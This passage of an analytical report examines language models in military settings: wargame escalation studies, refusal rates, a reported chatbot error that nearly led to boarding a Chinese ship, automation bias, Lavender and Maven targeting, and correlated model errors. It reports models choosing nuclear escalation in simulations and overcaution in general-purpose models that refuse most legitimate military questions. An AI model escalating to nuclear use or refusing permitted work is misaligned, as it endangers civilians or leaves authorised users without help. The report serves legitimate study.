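Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Part of the gap comes from counting. They counted single answers, and Payne counted games in which nuclear use happened at least once. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independently of the other turns. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, the chance of at least one use is

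1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent.

That is well below 64 per cent, let alone 86. The rest probably comes from differences between the models and from the game itself, in which opponents retaliate, players remember past betrayals and time runs out. A one-off question has none of these features, so it may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give over several days of a real crisis.

Whether these choices count as errors is also debatable. Payne's games had winners, and Claude won eight of its twelve against the other two models. A model that escalated in order to win was arguably pursuing the game's goal. Comparisons with people are more relevant, but there are few of them. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models playing a US–China wargame could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

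Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, tried to reduce escalation with changes that any user could make. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peaceful steps up to 60 for nuclear ones. The average score at a temperature of 1 was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to almost zero cut the average by 48 per cent, to 3.33. Telling the model to write private thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the average by only 8 per cent.

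They conclude that calls to restrict the models in national security are premature. The experiment shows that a few words of instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it covers one small model, with ten runs per condition, and the score ignores whether a country achieved its aims. Scores still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly. Added text can presumably also make a model more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added text about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points.

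### Refusals

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests about weapons, violence and terrorism, but soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about all three. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 general-purpose models. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and stands to gain from evidence that general-purpose models refuse too much.

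Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 per cent and DeepSeek R1 25.8 per cent. Some models also deflected, changing the subject or answering only in generalities, in up to 21.3 per cent of cases. The results are a little more credible because one of EdgeRunner's own military models, built on an open model from OpenAI, refused 96.7 per cent.

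The company asked the veterans for realistic and common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. The set therefore leaves out work that no model would refuse, such as travel forms and maintenance schedules, and its refusal rates do not represent ordinary military work. Refusal rates were much lower on the other benchmarks. The highest rate in ARMOR 2025 was 1.7 per cent, but Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions by hand to keep violence out. In WARBENCH, rates ranged from 0.7 to 18.4 per cent.

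GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. It was also in the nuclear benchmark, where Jensen and colleagues asked models to choose from a list that included a nuclear strike and found refusals rare across all of them. Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on the form of the request than on the gravity of the decision. Li and colleagues found that refusals also varied by region, even when the violence was comparable. All three closed models refused the scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region.

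So a refusal is weak evidence that a model has recognised a real danger, and a low refusal rate does little to show that a model is fit for military use. The three models in WARBENCH small enough to run on a laptop hardly ever refused, but they failed more than 60 per cent of the legal tests. A refusal at least makes it obvious to users that they need to look elsewhere, which a fluent wrong answer does not.

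### What a good average leaves open

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, rating each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. To separate what a model can do from what it does dependably, METR estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50 per cent length for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. That is impressive, but the model would still fail about half its attempts at tasks of that length. The 80 per cent length is shorter and still allows one failure in five. A commander who needs 99 successes in 100 would have to limit the model to even shorter tasks.

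A model's average score also depends on the mix of cases. Besides legality, Li and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal and 0.76 when one outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Weaker models fell further, with Llama 4 Maverick dropping from 0.83 to 0.51 in the same comparison. Slightly more than half of the scenarios had very unequal forces, so a benchmark with fewer of them would have given the same models higher averages.

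Poor information lowered scores more than terrain did. Claude's overall score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the sentences in a scenario, and to 0.52 when they removed 60 per cent. Contradictory reports did more harm, lowering the score to 0.48 at 40 per cent. The models became no more cautious as the information got worse. They tended to rely on whatever remained, such as raw troop numbers, or to pick one of two conflicting reports and ignore the other. An officer reading the plan would have had little warning that the information behind it was inadequate.

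Averages of harm can mislead in the same way. In Drinkall's simulations, a strike on a dual-use target such as a bridge or railway station was estimated to kill between 5 and 30 people, or 14 on average, and a strike on a hospital 210. A hypothetical run with 17 typical dual-use strikes and one hospital strike would average about 25 deaths per strike, which is within the range for dual-use targets alone. Drinkall therefore also reported the worst strike in each run, which is more useful than the average for deciding whether to trust a model with targeting.

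### What the tests leave out

None of these studies used classified data. The scenarios come from published scholarship, public manuals and databases of past wars, the kind of text models learn from. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could recite from memory, but one of their two checks works only on open models, so closed models may still have memorised some of the battles they were tested on. A current intelligence report contains names, codewords and events that are not in any public model's training data. Models could perform considerably worse on such reports, and outsiders have no way to test this.

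The tests also don't reproduce the conditions of live operations. ARMOR 2025 has no deceptive enemy or faulty sensors, and Drinkall left out random events and uncertain information. Time pressure is barely covered, though Li and colleagues timed the three small models on a gaming laptop, where the uncompressed versions took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision against a five-second limit.

The largest omission from these experiments is real users, who would read the answer and could doubt it, ask again or overrule it. The benchmarks therefore don't measure how often a person would catch a model's error. An experienced planner might reject the hospital strike immediately, or might approve it at the end of a night shift because the previous 50 suggestions were sound.

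The models tested also differ from those in service. None of these studies tested the government editions on GenAI.mil. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own standing instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the same model without them, and recommend testing each configured system separately.

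## How can one wrong answer lead to the use of force?

A wrong answer can lead to the use of force when each person who handles it assumes that someone else has checked it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a similar case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo and an intelligence report then described the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.

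### How solid the account is

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources. Only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, as Schuler noted in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). Many other outlets ran the story, but they summarised CNN's reporting without independently confirming it.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the incident, telling Ornedo for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats each day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

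CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

### From a question to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Rules on which tools an analyst may use, and for what, should have been the first safeguard. But Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no common rule for verifying a model's output before using it in an operation. Even an approved tool would have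 offered limited protection, because approval for a network certifies that a system can hold the data safely, not that its answers are accurate.

Accounts differ on what happened next. In most of them, the chatbot itself combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) from government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both kinds of material. If the chatbot could search the databases, it was almost certainly a system inside the protected boundary. If the analyst pasted the intelligence in, it could have been a commercial chatbot, and the analyst may have exposed secrets in addition to producing a false report.

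The chatbot incorrectly identified nuclear weapons components in the cargo. The analyst could have caught the error by going back to the manifest and the intercepts, but missed it, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This check is harder than it sounds because a conclusion drawn from several documents appears in none of them, so an analyst has no original to compare it with. Many industrial goods also have both civil and nuclear uses. Suppose the manifest had listed vacuum pumps, which food packers and uranium-enrichment plants both buy. A model could have described them as enrichment equipment without misquoting anything, and an analyst who looked up the entry would have found the pumps there. Analysts normally gain confidence when two independent sources agree, but once a chatbot has merged the sources, it is hard to see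 whether the intercepts supported the claim on their own or the manifest affected how the model interpreted them.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This made the claim look official but, as far as the accounts show, added no new evidence.

The report went out across the military. The next safeguards should have been review before release and scepticism among readers, but TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* found no information on what verification took place before it reached the people preparing the operation. Wide circulation can also create false confidence. If three headquarters forward the same report, a commander may take the claim as confirmed, although all three are repeating one chatbot answer.

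Commanders began preparing an interception, and military aircraft took off. The commanders' approval was also a safeguard, but they were relying on the report, and its claim about nuclear components probably made them reluctant to wait. If the claim had been true, the ship might have delivered the components while analysts checked. People may therefore do the least checking on the most alarming false claims before acting on them.

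Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

None of the accounts explains what prompted this closer look. If a required review before every boarding caught the error, the safeguards worked, though late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on luck. Investigators would need to find out which it was before anyone could use the incident as evidence for or against existing safeguards. One of CNN's sources also said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but did not say how many.

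### How a standard format hides the model

Intelligence reports follow set formats partly to impose discipline on the writer. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Someone who completes such a report honestly has to ask what the evidence is, and readers learn to assume that the writer of a properly completed report has done so. The public accounts do not show whether the ship report fell under the directive.

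A language model can complete the report without being asked, so the layout no longer shows that an analyst did the work. A rough note saying that a chatbot had identified nuclear parts on a ship would probably have drawn questions immediately. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the same claim as regular intelligence when it appeared in the usual format.

Schuler points out that the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles already require its systems to be traceable. In an intelligence report, that would have to mean tracing each claim to its source. A general notice that AI assisted with the document would not be enough, because it would also be true if a model had only corrected the spelling. The commander needed to know that the sentence about nuclear components came from a chatbot, and which documents the chatbot had drawn on.

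### Would an analyst working alone have done better?

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots, so a false belief about a ship's cargo is not proof that AI made intelligence worse. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals.

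The case against the chatbot has more to do with speed and with how hard its conclusions are to question. Officers can ask a human analyst how she reached a conclusion and which part she doubts. A chatbot will also explain its answer on request, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe how it reached that answer. According to Ynetnews, veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the tools also put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute reports faster. This leaves less time for anyone to question the conclusions.

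### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is older than language models. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran the largest experiment on it in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

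People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Describing the system as highly tested also affected how people responded.

This fits a worry among the same veteran officials, reported by Ynetnews, that younger analysts used to these tools may trust them too readily. Using a chatbot every day does not necessarily teach someone where it fails. The experiment is limited as evidence about officers, though, because the participants were members of the public, nobody's life depended on the answer, and the advice was a short identification, far simpler than a written report.

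More recently, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Intelligence reports may have the same effect, since they also contain long explanations.

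Professional training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the other. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, they lowered the group's score on the three affected cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but the doctors' situation resembled the analyst's, because they could consult other sources and many presumably judged that they didn't need to.

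Automation bias can cause deaths within minutes when a weapon is involved. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the operators had about one minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

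People can also be wrong when the machine is right. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Simply telling officers to distrust their instruments would therefore replace some errors with others, so they need a way to find out whether the crew or the instruments are wrong.

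### What a real check needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to look at the evidence. The officials who stopped the ship operation had enough time because a merchant ship moves slowly and a boarding takes a while to organise, but the Patriot crew did not. A unit that wants the same protection for faster operations has to build in a delay or do most of the checking before the operation begins.

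The reviewer also needs evidence that did not come from the model. Suppose each of two reviewers misses half of all errors. If they work independently from the original sources, both will miss an error only a quarter of the time. If the second reads only the first's summary, nearly half of the errors may still get through. Asking a chatbot to check its own answer is similarly weak, because whatever caused the first error may well cause it again.

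The rarer an event is, the stronger the evidence for it needs to be. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and that a tool flags every such ship but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 ships, it will flag the one carrying components and about ten others, so each flag has only about a 9 per cent chance of being right. A commander who knew only that the tool cleared 99 per cent of ships without nuclear components might order a boarding that would probably find nothing. Earlier intelligence about a particular ship would improve the odds, but only if it was independent of the tool.

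Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the operation and must be able to use it without being penalised. An officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but can approve with one click, has an incentive to approve. So does an officer whose superiors judge performance by the speed of decisions. The people who rechecked the ship report evidently had this authority, or could reach someone who did, while aircraft were already in the air.

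A person familiar with military policy told CNN that there is no clear guidance on how a human in the decision process will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. Without such guidance, a rule requiring a person to approve every strike does not guarantee that person any time, evidence or freedom to refuse.

### Why lethal errors are different

An office worker who finds a wrong figure in a budget can usually correct it before it does more harm. Finding an error after a fatal strike may prevent another, but it cannot undo the deaths. Neither can compensation, such as the United States eventually paid to the families of the *Vincennes* victims. A review of a lethal decision therefore has to find any error before the weapon is fired.

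An adversary may also respond before anyone can correct the mistake. If US forces had boarded the ship, the crew and the Chinese government would have seen armed Americans seizing a Chinese vessel, without knowing that a chatbot's error was the reason. Washington might have discovered the error within the hour, but if someone had already opened fire, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the explanation while under pressure to respond. Iran rejected the American explanation that shooting down the airliner was an accident. Blaming a chatbot might not be any more convincing, particularly when the US government was promoting its lead in military AI.

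The law of war also requires checks before an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. The people who hold these duties cannot pass them to a chatbot or its supplier. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a staff with two days to plan a strike must do more to verify the target than a crew with one minute to defend itself.

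Boarding a ship is not necessarily an attack in this sense. In wartime, a navy may stop and search a neutral merchant ship outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is liable to capture. This standard is lower than the one for an attack, and a false intelligence report in a trusted format might have appeared to meet it. The law also generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The convincing presentation that makes a false report dangerous could therefore also help to excuse the officer who acted on it, which is a good reason to place clear responsibility on the people who write and release such reports.

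### Has a language model's error caused a strike?

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran. Their letter refers to public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in the Minab strike. According to Gulf News, the material the senators released does not independently establish either alleged failure.

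Two members of the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked for a White House briefing by 11 November. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they cited the ship incident and a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, apparently the strike in Minab. They listed the school strike as an example of AI misuse but did not assert that a chatbot had played a role in it, arguing that Americans have a right to know if a chatbot's faulty advice led to the deaths.

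Neither letter, as reported, cites an official finding that a language model contributed to the strike. Outdated map data would also be a different failure from the one on the ship. An old database can cause a targeting platform to send a weapon to the wrong building without a language model being involved, and a better one would not fix that. Someone checking the target against recent images might have caught the error.

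The senators want tradecraft standards strict enough that no circulated intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No review process can guarantee that, just as none has kept human errors out. It would be more practical to require analysts to mark every claim that came from a model and link it to its sources, and to require someone to check those sources before a commander uses the claim to justify force.

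## What changes when millions of people and decisions rely on the same models?

An error rate that one office would hardly notice can produce thousands of errors a day across an armed force. When more people use the same model for more queries and decisions, errors also become harder to review, and one fault can appear in many places at once. But this scale also gives the force a chance to find and fix faults that separate offices would probably never recognise.

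### More answers than anyone can check

If staff send a model 5 million queries a day and 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the model gives 50,000 wrong answers a day. These figures are illustrative, but plausible for a portal with over 2 million users in a week. If review catches 95 per cent of the wrong answers, 2,500 a day still get through.

Most of those errors would do little harm. But if one in a thousand affected an operation, the force would have two or three such errors a day, or about 900 a year.

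Catching 95 per cent of errors would also take a lot of work. At one minute per answer, reviewing 5 million answers takes about 83,000 hours, a day's work for more than 10,000 people on eight-hour shifts. In practice users review the answers they receive, so the share of errors they catch depends on how busy they are. A better model does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers. If the error rate halves while use triples, that number rises by half.

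### Rare targets

In the earlier illustration of a tool that flagged ships, false alarms outnumbered real finds, and their number increases with the area searched. Suppose a day's imagery shows 100,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

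In a test with equal numbers of launchers and other objects, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For 90 per cent to be correct in the field, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000.

A second detector with the same error rates could do nearly as well if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Analysts who kept only the objects that both flagged would then have 98 launchers and 10 false alarms. If the second detector were a copy of the first, all 999 false alarms would remain.

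### Lavender

The best-known account of large-scale machine-assisted targeting is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), about Israel's war in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

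About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man.

The magazine did not describe Lavender as a large language model. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) state in *Mind the Gap* that it is not a foundation model, the class of general-purpose systems that includes language models. They still regard it as a precedent for error-prone predictions that lead to civilian deaths.

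The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) rejects the account. In its statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify or predict who is a terrorist and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF (2024) maintains, on a page last updated in October 2026, that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for a strike. It says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack.

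Public evidence does not settle the dispute, since staff may not have followed the written rules under wartime pressure. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that casts some doubt on the denial. In it, an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He was discussing an operation in 2021, and the magazine's quotations from the lecture do not mention Lavender.

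If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no link to Hamas. This estimate is rough, since a sample of 300, for example, would leave a range of about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. The error rate probably also changed over time. One officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative at times included police and civil defence workers.

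A system can mark thousands of people by mistake while being wrong about only a tiny fraction of a population. Even 3,700 errors would be fewer than 2 for every 1,000 of Gaza's other residents.

The 20-second check would have caught few of these errors. An officer told +972 Magazine that a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, who would pass a check for a male voice. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, the checks would take one person roughly 18 years of full-time work, so the army would have had to assign many more analysts or approve far fewer targets.

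If the account is accurate, it shows how a force can use good average accuracy to justify skipping individual checks. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews probably result from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. These could just as easily affect people reviewing a language model's output, although none of this shows how often a language model would pick the wrong person.

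### The pace of American targeting

Language models have apparently increased the number of targets that US forces can process. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The article does not define "process" or explain which steps the models perform, and US forces do not necessarily strike every processed target. Tom's Hardware reported that Maven enabled the processing of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

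The same outlet reported that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 240 hours between them each day. That would allow about 14 minutes to review each of 1,000 targets, or less than three minutes for each of 5,000. Nobody has reported that a team this size reviews so many, but output can grow fivefold much faster than a staff can.

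Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military still classifies the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have assisted, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate or tell how typical this one targeter's experience is. The investigation found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia, from December 2017, reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, although the increase may have had other causes. The algorithms of that period recognised objects in images and were not language models.

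### Long chains of steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before a person sees the result. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is

- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent for 20 steps
- 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent for 100 steps.

A force that ran 10,000 of the 20-step tasks a day would get about 1,800 results with at least one error. An agent could fail at only about 1 step in 10,000 if it had to complete 100 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time.

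The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. If checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, the chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. But an agent recovers most easily from errors that cause an obvious failure, such as a program crash or a file that does not open. A false sentence in a summary causes no such failure. Later steps build on it, and the finished plan may look more convincing because all its parts agree with the false statement.

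### When a second model makes the same mistake

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 5 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Of the 50,000 wrong answers in the earlier illustration, 125 would get through instead of 2,500. But two copies of one model may miss the same 5 per cent, and then all 2,500 would still get through.

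Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a company preprint, reports that on benchmark questions with known answers, the correlation between errors (*ρ*) was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. With *p* at 5 per cent, two copies of one model would both miss 4.1 per cent of errors, or about 2,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers, and two different models would both miss 2.2 per cent, or about 1,100. A second opinion from a different model is worth having, but it would catch only a little over half of the 2,500 wrong answers that one reviewer would miss, while an independent reviewer would catch 95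 per cent of them. These estimates assume that errors in reviewing reports coincide as often as errors in answering benchmark questions, which nobody has shown.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found a large overlap in models' errors. It compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An armed force that buys the best model from each supplier may therefore get models with unusually similar errors.

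In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of this overlap presumably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts every model. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

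Voting among models can produce worse answers when several weak models outvote a strong one. When Chen combined three models of unequal quality, their majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best of the three on a hard set of questions. Combining equally good models beat repeated answers from the single best one by an average of 2.7 points.

Taking a vote among models cannot correct an error they all make. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. Chen also put 79 graduate-level science questions to a group of models. At least one model answered each question correctly when the questions came with a list of answers, but every model failed on ten of them without the list. Staff usually ask models open questions, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate how often all the available models would fail together.

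Choosing models that differ from one another helps reduce shared failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how different 38 models were by compressing samples of their writing. If two samples shrink much more when compressed together than separately, the models share patterns. On a measure where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086.

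Models from different suppliers can still be very similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks. An input designed to deceive one model may therefore deceive others, so an enemy might not need a separate attack for each. Even very different models can make the same error if every prompt includes the same out-of-date map.

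### Several suppliers, one platform

In September 2026 Emil Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. He argued that if that model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been left with an inferior tool, Vincent reported. He wants several models because the industry's leader changes every month, or perhaps every week.

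He is right about the risk of losing or outgrowing a supplier. After the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it took about six months to move 90 per cent of its classified work to other models. It could presumably have moved faster if approved alternatives had already been running on the same networks.

His argument is about performance and continuity, though, and doesn't show that a mix of models will catch errors. Three chatbots on a portal provide no cross-check unless someone compares their answers, and a user who keeps asking until one model gives the desired answer is worse off than with a single model. Variety still offers some protection, because if users divide evenly among three models, a fault peculiar to one reaches a third of them instead of everyone. But the department has to test three models and every update to each.

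The department is adding models, but it is also becoming more dependent on one platform. Cameron Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A 2025 Army agreement worth $10 billion merged 75 existing contracts with Palantir, which built Maven. The department has already replaced the language model inside Maven, but replacing Maven itself would mean rebuilding its connections to well over 150 data sources and retraining more than 100,000 users.

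Using one platform can prevent some errors. Six separate systems may hold six versions of a no-strike list, some of them out of date, whereas staff can correct a single list once for everyone. But if the single list is wrong, staff have no other system's list to check it against.

### One log and one fix

The same reasoning supports having many people use the same model. Suppose a fault affects 1 answer in 100,000. An office that sends 100 queries a day would see it about once every three years and would probably dismiss it as an oddity. Across 5 million queries a day, it would occur 50 times. Even if only one user in 50 noticed and reported it, a central team would receive about one report a day and could soon recognise the pattern. The team could then correct the model for everyone at once, which is much easier than retraining 2 million people who share a bad habit.

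*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Solomon, proposes an oversight committee that would keep a central log of every output from the military's language models. Each output would be linked to a supervising person and kept for at least five years. The committee could also investigate incidents and suspend a system that broke the rules.

A log records only what a model produced, so somebody still has to discover that an answer was wrong. If the error is in a travel claim, the finance office will eventually reject the form. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the force may never learn that it hit the wrong building. Central monitoring is therefore likely to work best for office errors and worst for targeting errors, unless the force investigates a sample of its strikes whether or not anyone complains.

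A central fix can correct one fault but introduce another for every user on the same day. The department could give each update to a few thousand users first and compare their results with everyone else's. Most users would then have the known fault for a few more days, so if the fault is in target nomination, the department might have to switch that function off while it tests the fix.

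## What does criticality demand that a language model cannot yet show?

Criticality is how much a mission or safety function depends on a component working correctly. Defence engineers ask for stronger proof when a failure would have worse consequences. A language model needs no special proof of safety to draft routine memos, but nobody has yet shown how one could meet the requirements for controlling a weapon. Intelligence summaries are harder to place because their level of criticality depends on whether the person who reads them actually checks them.

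### How the standard sets the level of proof

The US military's main system-safety standard is *MIL-STD-882E*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Suppliers must follow it when a contract cites it. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, hazards from AI and autonomous weapons have to go through the same process as any others.

Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a missile launching without a command, and put the possible result in one of four severity categories:

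- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone at least a day's work, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
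- Negligible: anything smaller.

These categories cover harm to people, property and the environment. An ammunition order sent to the wrong port could ruin an operation without falling into any of the higher categories, so software with a low safety rating may still be essential to the mission.

Next, the engineers estimate how likely the result is over the life of the item. The levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable and eliminated, the last meaning that the hazard can no longer occur. In the standard's example figures, "frequent" starts at a probability of 1 in 10 and "improbable" is below 1 in a million. Severity and probability together determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic hazard is still a medium risk when it is improbable.

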